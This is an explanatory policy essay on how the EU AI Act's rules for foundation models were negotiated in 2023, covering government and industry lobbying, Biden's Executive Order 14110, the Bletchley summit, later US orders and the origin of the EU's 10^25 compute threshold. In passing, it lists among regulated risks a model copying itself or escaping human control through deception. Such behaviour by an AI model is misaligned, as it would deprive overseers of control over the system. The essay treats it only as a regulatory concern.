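Germany and France had industrial reasons to worry about the rules. Mistral launched in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had only 18 employees that autumn, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. Parliament's mandate made no exception for small developers.

Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founder of Mistral and an adviser to it, wrote that the AI Act's provisions effectively prohibited European large language models from emerging. He also helped organise an open letter in June 2023 in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the United States.

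On 23 November 2023, the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE and its national counterparts, including members in France, Germany and Italy, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*. It supported the governments' "recent moves" to limit the rules on foundation models to transparency. It also gave the most specific cost figure, warning that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 complying with the Act to put a single AI-enabled product on the market.

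However, that figure does not support exempting models. It comes from a study for the Commission's original impact assessment, and the 2021 bill had no rules for foundation models. So it estimates the cost of regulating products, which is the approach DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep. A small company's costs could even rise if it has to make its product safe without help from the model's developer.

Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, that compliance would add about 1 percent to the cost of developing fairly advanced models, though not the very largest. He concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it. The estimate suggests that compliance is unlikely to ruin companies that train models on this scale. It is less informative about small developers with cheaper models, because fixed costs such as lawyers and outside testers would take up a larger share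 of their budgets.

The burden on European companies was a weak reason to oppose tiers. In October, The Future Society counted about ten providers that would fall into the upper tier, including the American companies Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha may have expected to reach that tier as they grew, but the three governments gave a different reason. According to Reuters, they feared that customers would trust small European providers less if only the large, mostly American ones had to follow the rules. This is a reason to give every provider the same duties, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the duties are too expensive.

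### What ministers said about their reasons

Wissing was well placed to bring the G7's ideas into the EU debate. When the G7 countries agreed on the code, he was leading a delegation to Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the US government, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). The trip put the minister in direct contact with the Americans in the days before Germany's opposition became public.

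But Wissing did not cite the G7 when speaking to Reuters after the non-paper, and argued for regulating only applications because Europe should "play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, spoke of balancing the use of AI's opportunities with limiting its risks. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, told diplomats and industry representatives from the three countries that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023) reports that by 26 November Wissing was proposing that standard-setting organisations regulate AI models.

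The French government also objected that the proposed obligations were too stringent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. David Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to domestic ties as possible motives. Germany's government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O was a close ally of President Macron.

Germany's position did change that autumn. In Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, an open letter to Wissing, Habeck and Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 15 associations of authors and translators protested that Germany was abandoning an earlier consensus among member states on regulating AI by law. The change coincided with the G7 code, but also with the presidency's first detailed proposal for tiers and with heavy lobbying by companies. Ministers spoke about industry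 and hardly mentioned the G7, so it seems more likely that they reached their position for other reasons and used the code to support it.

### How industry used the same argument

Companies had appealed to international approaches before the G7 finished its code. The executives' letter of June 2023 called for a transatlantic framework, according to heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*. One of the framework's purposes was to create "a legally binding level playing field", so the signatories did not want it to be purely voluntary.

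Google went further towards self-regulation in its October paper. It called the tiers out of step with international co-regulatory approaches and asked for an AI Act that was "consistent and compatible with international efforts". It proposed that the law regulate general-purpose systems only in high-risk uses, and that the Commission work with industry and AI experts to draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models. If legislators insisted on another tier, Google wanted the Act to state the objective of addressing new risks and leave the details, including how to decide which models were covered, to voluntary codes.

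Google also treated a voluntary promise differently from a legal duty. In July it had committed at the White House to internal and external red-teaming. In its October paper, it told the EU that a universal mandate for external red-teaming was "disproportionate", because there were no settled standards, qualified testers were scarce and outsiders might learn trade secrets. These difficulties are real, and a company can reasonably accept outside testing on its own terms while opposing a general requirement. But a voluntary commitment was a poor substitute for the duty Parliament wanted, because the company would still decide who tested its models and how much they saw.

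Some of Google's language reappeared in November in CIP's *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023). Both texts object, in identical words, that a separate category for widely used general-purpose AI would overlap with other parts of the Act and leave companies unsure of the law. Both also recommend performance-based tests as "the closest approximation of risk". The letter either drew on Google's paper or shares a source with it. In both cases, it is weaker evidence of an independent European view than its title suggests.

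On 27 November, six trade associations made a more cautious appeal in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, which represents software companies. Without naming the G7, they asked that any duties for foundation models "take into account the ongoing multinational and multi-stakeholder fora" and allow co-regulation, in which industry and experts help to write the rules. They still wanted the Act to address models to some extent, and asked for it to include a formal mechanism through which model providers would share information with the companies using their models.

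The international argument was only a small part of industry's case. Neither DIGITALEUROPE nor the European Round Table for Industry mentioned the G7 in its November statement. Both focused on competitiveness and on limiting the Act to high-risk uses. Companies also had many chances to make these points in private. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. The count doesn't show which arguments worked.

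### The case against voluntary rules

Parliament's negotiators had rejected voluntary commitments as a substitute for law before the G7 code came out. In an interview with Axios during a visit to Washington in September 2023, Tudorache called the White House commitments "a good start" that "will not suffice". The commitments relied on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass", and he saw them as a stopgap.

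Tudorache cited the EU's experience with a code of conduct on misinformation, probably the code of practice on disinformation that large online platforms signed in 2018. The EU had hoped the code would be enough to deal with social media. Years later, Tudorache said, it realised that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". The EU adopted binding rules for platforms, the Digital Services Act, in 2022.

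The comparison fits some parts of the non-paper better than others. An authority can easily check whether a developer has published a model card, but judging whether a platform has done enough about disinformation is much harder. Most of the G7's actions, such as reducing risks and preventing misuse, are more like the platform's task, because compliance is hard to judge. The non-paper would also have repeated the sequence Tudorache regretted, with voluntary compliance first and sanctions only after repeated failures.

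The non-paper met immediate resistance in Parliament, where an official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war". The Spanish presidency replied only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement, according to Table.Media. Voss, a centre-right member, also rejected the proposal, despite having criticised an earlier plan in Parliament for treating too many harmless activities as high-risk. In a post quoted by Meyer, Voss argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If the three governments accepted that developers should have these duties, they needed another reason for keeping them out of the law.

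Experts and campaigners put pressure on the governments directly. On 26 November Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, addressed an open letter to President Macron, Chancellor Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Its signatories wanted governments to regulate AI instead of letting companies regulate themselves (Euronews, 2023). Two days later, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that a weakened or failed AI Act would be "a historic failure" (quoted in Bareis). Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation for foundation models.

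In Amnesty International's *EU*, secretary general Agnès Callamard accused technology companies of using a "false dichotomy" between innovation and regulation to avoid accountability. She pointed to harm from AI in policing, welfare and border control. The three governments were still willing to regulate particular uses of AI like these, so her examples did not answer the non-paper's argument about models. Her stronger point was the political one that a few companies should not set the terms of the law that would govern them.

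Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, drew the opposite conclusion from the international texts. Three days before the non-paper appeared, Benifei mentioned the G7 code, the US order and the British summit while explaining why Parliament felt an urge to reach agreement, according to IAPP. Benifei said the EU wanted "to put our chip on the table" on how to regulate AI and protect fundamental rights. Agence Europe reported that by 27 November Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct for foundation models, but only alongside binding duties.

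## Whether the US order and the Bletchley summit reassured the Europeans

The US order seemed to weaken a common objection to regulating foundation models, that Europe would burden its own developers while the United States left its companies free. Benifei could therefore count the order among the reasons to finish the AI Act.

### The fear of regulating alone

The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether American or European. It still puts European companies at a disadvantage because the EU is their home market. Mistral would have to comply from its first product, when it had few customers to spread the cost over. An American competitor could grow at home without a comparable law and enter Europe later, with more revenue to pay for compliance.

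The EU was generally happy to be the first to regulate AI other than foundation models, according to Hadrien Pouget's *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Foundation models were more controversial because some member states hoped to build up their own developers. Some Europeans also suspected that the leading American companies were calling for strict rules to keep smaller rivals out. That suspicion fits poorly with Google's October paper, which opposed a separate tier for the most capable models. Doubts that Washington would ever act against its own industry further weakened the EU's will to regulate these models.

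Going first might also have an advantage. Brookings thought the AI Act might set a global precedent, as the EU's data protection law had done, because international companies want to keep access to the European market. An American company that followed the EU's rules everywhere would gain no cost advantage from the lack of a law at home. But in 2024 it was still too early to know whether companies would do this, and hesitant governments had even less evidence in late 2023.

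### How the order reached private companies

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new legal powers, so it must rely on those the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Most of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) therefore tells agencies what to do. For example, it gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming.

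President Biden imposed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Title VII of the act lets the government gather information from private companies to assess the country's industrial base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*. The order cites the act as a whole, but the duties it imposes are likewise to provide information. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

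The companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held each model's weights, and how they secured those weights. They also had to provide red-team results and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST issued its guidance, they had to report any tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

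Several of these subjects were already on the White House list of July 2023, but the order made disclosure compulsory, so a company could no longer withhold troubling results from the government. However, the interim rule covered only tests that a company had conducted, so a company that had not tested its model for a particular danger had nothing to report about it.

Biden also used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The order made no exception for allies, so a European company that rented American computers for a large enough training run could have been reported.

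### What only Congress could do

The order required companies to tell the government about risks, but not to reduce them. A developer could report that its model made biological weapons easier to obtain and still release it without breaking the order. Brookings noted that, apart from reporting, the order imposed no regulation on private companies, and that no existing model was known to exceed its initial compute threshold. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can compel evaluations, request corrective action and impose fines.

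Duties of that kind would have needed a new US law. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for general-purpose models, run by an independent body. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was holding forums on AI. But New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* (2023) said it was uncertain where these efforts would lead, and noted that the previous Congress had failed to pass even a bipartisan privacy bill. The order itself gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The administration was still asking for advice on questions that EU negotiators were trying to settle in law.

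### Pouget's case for reassurance

Pouget published the commentary on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order and eight days before the talks in Brussels broke down. Pouget argued that the order helped the EU in two ways.

The first was political. The voluntary commitments of July had been "cold comfort to Europeans", but the order moved towards enforceable requirements and showed that the US government was willing to restrict American companies, so member states that feared acting alone would have less reason to resist.

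The second was practical. EU negotiators were struggling to decide which models to regulate and how. They could use the order's definitions as a reference and ask companies for similar information. They could also follow its method of setting duties first and refining them later, by passing a law and leaving the details to delegated or implementing acts. That would give Europeans time to develop standards with the United States. Pouget did not consider the order a blueprint, and wrote that new legislation from Congress "remains crucial for the future".

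The practical argument is better supported by later events. Four weeks after the order, the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a draft with the order's compute figure. But the EU already had some of the ideas on Pouget's list. In December 2022, the Council had proposed leaving the rules for general-purpose systems to an implementing act.

The political argument depends on why governments were hesitating. It works for a government that accepted binding duties in principle but did not want to act alone. A government that found the duties too expensive for its own developers would gain much less from the order, because American companies would still not have to do what Parliament was asking of European ones. French or German officials could agree with everything Pouget wrote about the order and still conclude that the EU was about to go further than the United States.

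### The opposition hardened anyway

The talks looked more promising before the order than after it. Heywood (2023) reported that negotiators agreed on general guidance for advanced foundation models at the trilogue of 24 October, but that new disagreements then threatened to derail the law. France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models ten days after Biden signed the order, and proposed self-regulation nine days later.

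This shows that any reassurance from the order was too weak to outweigh the other pressures on the three governments, though they might have resisted even harder without it. The presidency had turned its idea of tiers into draft legal text on 5 November, which gave governments and companies something specific to oppose. In public, ministers mostly cited Europe's competitiveness, and the order left the gap between American and European duties largely in place.

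The order may even have made the three governments' position easier to defend, because it showed a major government dealing with advanced models through disclosure, technical standards and voluntary promises. The compulsory model card in their non-paper was also a disclosure duty, although it would have informed customers, while the American reports went to the government. There is no sign that the three governments took the idea from the US order, and developers had already been publishing model cards for years.

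The three governments accepted binding duties in December, after a month of pressure from Parliament, experts and campaigners, and after the Commission had offered them a softer text. The pressure and the softer text explain their change of position more directly than reassurance from the US order and the summit, though that reassurance might have had a delayed effect.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

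The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, 29 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, including those of the United States, China, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They affirmed that they would work together to develop AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The declaration did not commit anyone to legislate, so France, Germany and Italy did not contradict it when they opposed binding rules in Brussels a week later.

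On the summit's second day, leading developers agreed with governments to have new models independently tested before release, according to Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The agreement went further than the US order, under which the government would mainly receive the results of companies' own tests, but it depended on the companies' cooperation. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, and the United States was setting up its own within NIST.

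The most relevant contribution for the EU was Commission President von der Leyen's speech, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023). She set out four pillars for managing the risks of very complex AI: well-funded independent scientists, international standards for testing, the reporting and follow-up of every significant incident, and a system of alerts from trusted outsiders. She took incident reporting from aviation, where airlines and regulators investigate errors and publish the results. She argued that developers must also act quickly on problems that appear after release, because nobody can test complex algorithms exhaustively.

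Von der Leyen said that companies' responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of their models, which was also the reasoning behind the two-tier approach. She did not think corporate responsibility was enough, so she wanted governments to adopt binding rules and public authorities to have powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Sixteen days later, France, Germany and Italy put self-regulation first in their non-paper.

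Von der Leyen also described a European AI Office that would oversee the most advanced models, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. The EU institutions were already discussing the office in the AI Act negotiations before the summit, but the summit gave it possible partners, and she said it should be open to cooperation with the new British and American institutes. This offered modest reassurance that the EU would not be the only government examining advanced models, even if it was the only one with a law to enforce.

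### Whether the order helped supporters of binding rules

The order suited Parliament's argument better than the July commitments had, because it replaced part of the self-discipline that Tudorache distrusted with a legal duty to report. Benifei named the order alongside the G7 code and the British summit, but he did not credit it with any particular effect.

The Commission made less use of the order than might be expected. Von der Leyen spoke at Bletchley three days after Biden signed the order, and the prepared text of her speech mentioned the G7 process and the American safety institute but not the order. She defended the AI Act as a way to support innovation while regulating only high risks, and did not argue that the United States was moving in the same direction.

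New America, a Washington think tank, made a stronger claim one week after the deal. It wrote that EU legislators had entered the last trilogue with the order "fresh in their minds" and were determined to settle the remaining disputes, but it did not quote a negotiator or cite a source. It said the legislators were also thinking of the November crisis at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, left and returned within five days. That crisis overlapped with the publication of the non-paper, and opponents of self-regulation could point to it as evidence that AI companies' internal governance was unreliable. Even if New America was right about what legislators had in mind, the order's effect is hard to separate from that of the OpenAI crisis.

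### Did the fear of losing the lead hurry the EU?

The order might also have spurred the EU to compete. On this view, European leaders wanted the prestige of writing the first major AI law and hurried to finish when they saw the US and UK taking the initiative. David Haber (2024) made a version of this argument in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, writing that the order and the British summit "leveled the balance of tech regulatory power" and that the EU then took back its leading position.

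Some evidence suggests that leadership mattered to Europeans. On the day the order came out, von der Leyen called the EU a regulatory frontrunner, and Benifei wanted to put the EU's "chip on the table". Pouget noted that, without an agreed law, member states were in limbo when they discussed AI with other governments.

But Haber described a change in the EU's standing and did not report that any negotiator gave way because of it. Haber is the chief executive of Lakera, an AI security company with a commercial interest in the law's importance, and used the article to urge businesses to prepare for the Act. Haber also gave the rise of generative AI a larger role than foreign competition, and recalled policymakers' fear that the technology would outpace their law.

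The EU's own calendar, which didn't depend on Biden's order, explains the hurry at least as well. Spain's presidency of the Council would end on 31 December, and the European elections were due in June 2024. Pouget warned that missing the end-of-year deadline could delay the Act until late 2024.

The race also explains the timing of the deal better than its content. Negotiators in a hurry could have ended the dispute by either accepting or dropping the duties Parliament wanted for foundation models. Urgency could even have helped the three governments, because they could threaten to block the law unless they got concessions. Parliament nevertheless held out in a final trilogue that lasted more than 30 hours, according to New America.

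### From revocation to a voluntary scheme

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a copy of the US Code notes at CustomsMobile, so it was one item in a long list. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months. In 2024, Brookings had said that one of the order's main weaknesses was that a later president could undo it "with the stroke of a pen".

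The voluntary cooperation associated with Bletchley outlasted the compulsory reporting. The AI centre at NIST still had agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration had started this testing, partly following the British institute's example.

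In 2026, concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks led the Trump administration to reconsider its approach. In an early draft of a new order, the administration asked companies for access to advanced models 90 days before release, but it withdrew the draft after industry complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. In 2023, France and Germany had made a similar argument about American competitors.

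Trump signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It differs from Biden's order in almost every way that mattered to the Europeans.

| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that bring a model into scope | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health, including weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
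| How the government decides which models count | A published compute threshold, until the Secretary of Commerce sets other conditions | Classified tests, followed by a decision by the director of the National Security Agency |
| What companies provide | Information on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it |
| Legal status for companies | Compulsory | Voluntary |

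The new scheme is more ambitious in one respect, because officials could learn more by using a model themselves than by reading its developer's test results. But the developer decides whether to give them access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

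Outsiders could not easily judge the scheme either. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it asks companies to accept four levels of checks, including review by outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision. All the signatories except xAI had made the voluntary commitments of 2023, so American policy had largely returned to where it stood before Biden's order. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called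 it only "a start". Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), but Basu describes it as changing the official term from "AI" to "Super Intelligence".

### The risk of tying a law to an executive order

The revocation did not change any company's duties in Europe, because the AI Act does not refer to the US order. It might have if negotiators had taken Pouget's practical advice too literally and written the Act to rely on a reference to the American definition of the models it covers. The EU would then have had to amend its law or rely on a text no longer in force. Copying a definition or a number into a law avoids this problem.

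The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than six months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order's reporting duties and the Act's duties for these models were therefore never in force at the same time. Any government that accepted the Act because it expected the United States to regulate alongside the EU had lost that assurance before the Act's duties took effect.

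Whatever their actual motives, hesitant European governments had a good reason to discount the US order in November 2023. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while the EU can change a regulation only if the Commission proposes an amendment and Parliament and the Council agree. A government that relied on the order was accepting a lasting obligation in return for a policy that might end after the next American election, a year away.

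An act of Congress would be a more durable counterpart to the AI Act than an executive order. By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two weeks later, at the launch of an industry accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

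## Computing power as the trigger: 10^26 in Washington, 10^25 in Brussels

Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act both use training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention. President Biden's order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and EU negotiators set theirs ten times lower, at 10^25. The thresholds are a good test of whether the order influenced the EU deal, because a number is easier to trace between documents than a general attitude to regulation.

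### The American test

The order's reporting duties applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model is trained on broad data, works in a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from unlabelled material such as web pages. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

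The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

A developer cannot be sure whether a model fits this definition before training and testing it. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, a much simpler interim rule required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (integer or floating-point). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a fairly small model could be dangerous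 if it specialised in biology. In May 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no publicly known model exceeded 10^26 operations and only one exceeded the biological threshold.

The order's third test covered hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster had to report it if the machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would perform a total of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumes chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed (Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*), which would stretch the run to 29 days. He puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 50,000 of them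 to meet the test. In effect, the order made companies report any site that could train a reportable model within about a month.

### The EU test

The AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. Either it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

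*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the text of 6 December 2023 from the final trilogue, lets providers contest the presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

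Compute therefore shifts the burden of proof in the EU but does not alone determine how a model is classified. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The interim American rule was cruder. Companies had to report a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a biological model, however harmless or dangerous it was.

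The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Under the December compromise text, the Commission "is empowered" to do this as technology develops, but under the final Act it "shall" do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The final wording is closer to a duty, though the Commission still judges when a change is necessary.

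| | Executive Order 14110 (interim rule) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Operations that count | Integer or floating-point | Floating-point |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second | No test |
| Effect of crossing the main threshold | Duty to report to the government | Presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities |
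| Way to contest it | None in the order | Provider can submit arguments to the Commission |
| Who can change it | Secretary of Commerce | Commission, by delegated act |

### A worked example

A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

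A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about one twelfth of the EU threshold and less than one hundredth of the American one. Training the same model would reach 10^25 operations at about 24 trillion tokens. Reaching 10^26 would take about 240 trillion tokens, so in practice a developer would also make the model larger.

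OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4, its most capable model in 2023. An outside estimate in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts it at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. If the estimate is roughly right, GPT-4 fell into the EU's upper tier but would not have been reportable in the United States under the interim rule.

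The two thresholds also differ in cost, which Clark estimates at about $10 million for a training run at the EU threshold and $104 million for one at the American threshold. Clark assumes an H100 chip running at 40 percent efficiency, which performs about 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $6.9 million, which Clark raises by half to allow for bugs and failed attempts.

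The Future Society estimated much higher costs, €234 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations and almost €2 billion for one trained with 10^26. It assumed that developers would buy the chips and other hardware, and added a year's salaries. Clark counted only the cost of renting chips for a training run. The lower estimate is more useful for predicting how many companies will cross the threshold, because a company can train one model on rented chips without buying a data centre. In later guidance, the European Commission put the cost of reaching the EU threshold in the tens of millions of euros, closer to Clark's figure.

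### The case against counting operations

In its October 2023 paper against the tiered approach, Google argued that compute is a poor measure of risk. It accepted that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable only when the design, training method and data stay the same. Better methods let developers reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and small models such as Mistral 7B performed surprisingly well. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a dangerous small model.

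Google also argued that two models trained with the same number of operations can pose very different risks. In its example, one developer checks its data for bias and errors and keeps testing the model for safety after release, while the other does neither. Google preferred to classify models by how they perform in tests, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how a factory made them.

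Google's example shows that a regulator cannot tell from compute whether a model is safe, but the threshold is meant only to identify models that need closer examination. Both developers in the example would have to test their models, and those tests would show the difference between them. *Training Compute Thresholds* similarly recommends using compute as "an initial filter" to find models that deserve further scrutiny.

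Compute also has an advantage over test results, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The Future Society defended it as a practical indicator of risk before anyone knows what a model will do or who will use it. Google acknowledged that performance tests were "still very nascent" and would need constant revision. Legislators who wanted a usable legal test in 2023 had few alternatives to compute.

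Google's point about efficiency is harder to answer. *Training Compute Thresholds* agrees that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which weakens the link between any fixed threshold and the risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also expects a compute threshold to "decay over time". The Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations, but this helps with a small, dangerous model only after somebody has noticed the danger.

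### Did the idea come from the US order?

The order came too late to give the EU the idea of a compute trigger, since the Spanish presidency had already proposed one on 17 October. Google's paper is less conclusive because it is dated only October 2023, with no day given, but its criticism of the categories in the presidency's note shows that industry already took the proposal seriously. American officials might have described their plans to Europeans in private before publication, though the EU documents contain no evidence of this.

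Washington and Brussels could both draw on the same earlier research, including the July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits a research group, which it calls the Center for AI Governance, with suggesting that capable models be regulated through compute. A drafter in Brussels who followed this research could have got the idea of counting operations without the American order.

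### Did the number come from the order?

The presidency's October note left the threshold blank, but by 28 November its draft contained the figure 10^26. The July paper had been available throughout, so it does not explain the timing. The order explains it better, because four weeks earlier it had turned an example in a research paper into a working legal rule. The presidency probably borrowed the figure from the order, though it could still have planned to fill in the number later and taken it from the paper.

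The definition of a floating-point operation is stronger evidence. The order defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and then explains how computers represent such numbers. The compromise text of 6 December has the same 35-word definition, word for word. Two drafters could easily choose the same round number, but they are very unlikely to write the same technical definition independently. Unless both copied an unknown third text, somebody on the EU side copied the American definition in the five weeks after Biden signed the order.

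The EU drafters took only part of the American scheme. The order defines and counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU text counts only floating-point operations. The compromise also has no counterpart to the order's biological threshold or cluster test. A specialised biological model would often fall outside the EU tiers anyway, because they cover only models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

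By 6 December, the negotiators had also replaced 10^26 with 10^25. Shortly before the final trilogue, The Future Society described the thresholds as "hotly debated, with figures ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP", but did not say who supported which figure. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range but cites The Future Society as its source. The range was wide, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above used 840 times as much compute as the lowest figure.

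The American threshold of 10^26 operations was the highest option under discussion. The Future Society counted no models above it, so the upper tier would have been empty when the deal was made unless other criteria brought models in. The Future Society, which was campaigning for strict rules, listed "unreasonably high thresholds" among the weak options on the table. It recommended binding requirements from 10^24 operations, a level it estimated ten models had reached.

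### Why the Commission said it chose 10^25

The Commission explained the 10^25 threshold in questions and answers issued after the deal and reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said the threshold captures the "currently most advanced" general-purpose AI models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Commission considered it reasonable to put extra obligations on these models because nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough. It called compute "a first proxy" for capabilities and said the threshold could move up or down.

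The Commission's explanation is the closest available evidence to a participant's account. The Commission took part in the trilogues, and the compromise text of 6 December was a revision of one of its drafts. It published the explanation within days, although by then it also had a deal to defend. In it, the Commission does not mention the US order and justifies the threshold as a number that would include the models the EU wanted to cover.

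The estimates of the time also fit this explanation. They put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold but below the US one, so going from 10^26 to 10^25 was the smallest change by a whole power of ten that would cover it. The Future Society counted only one other model between the two thresholds, from Inflection AI, and marked it as unconfirmed.

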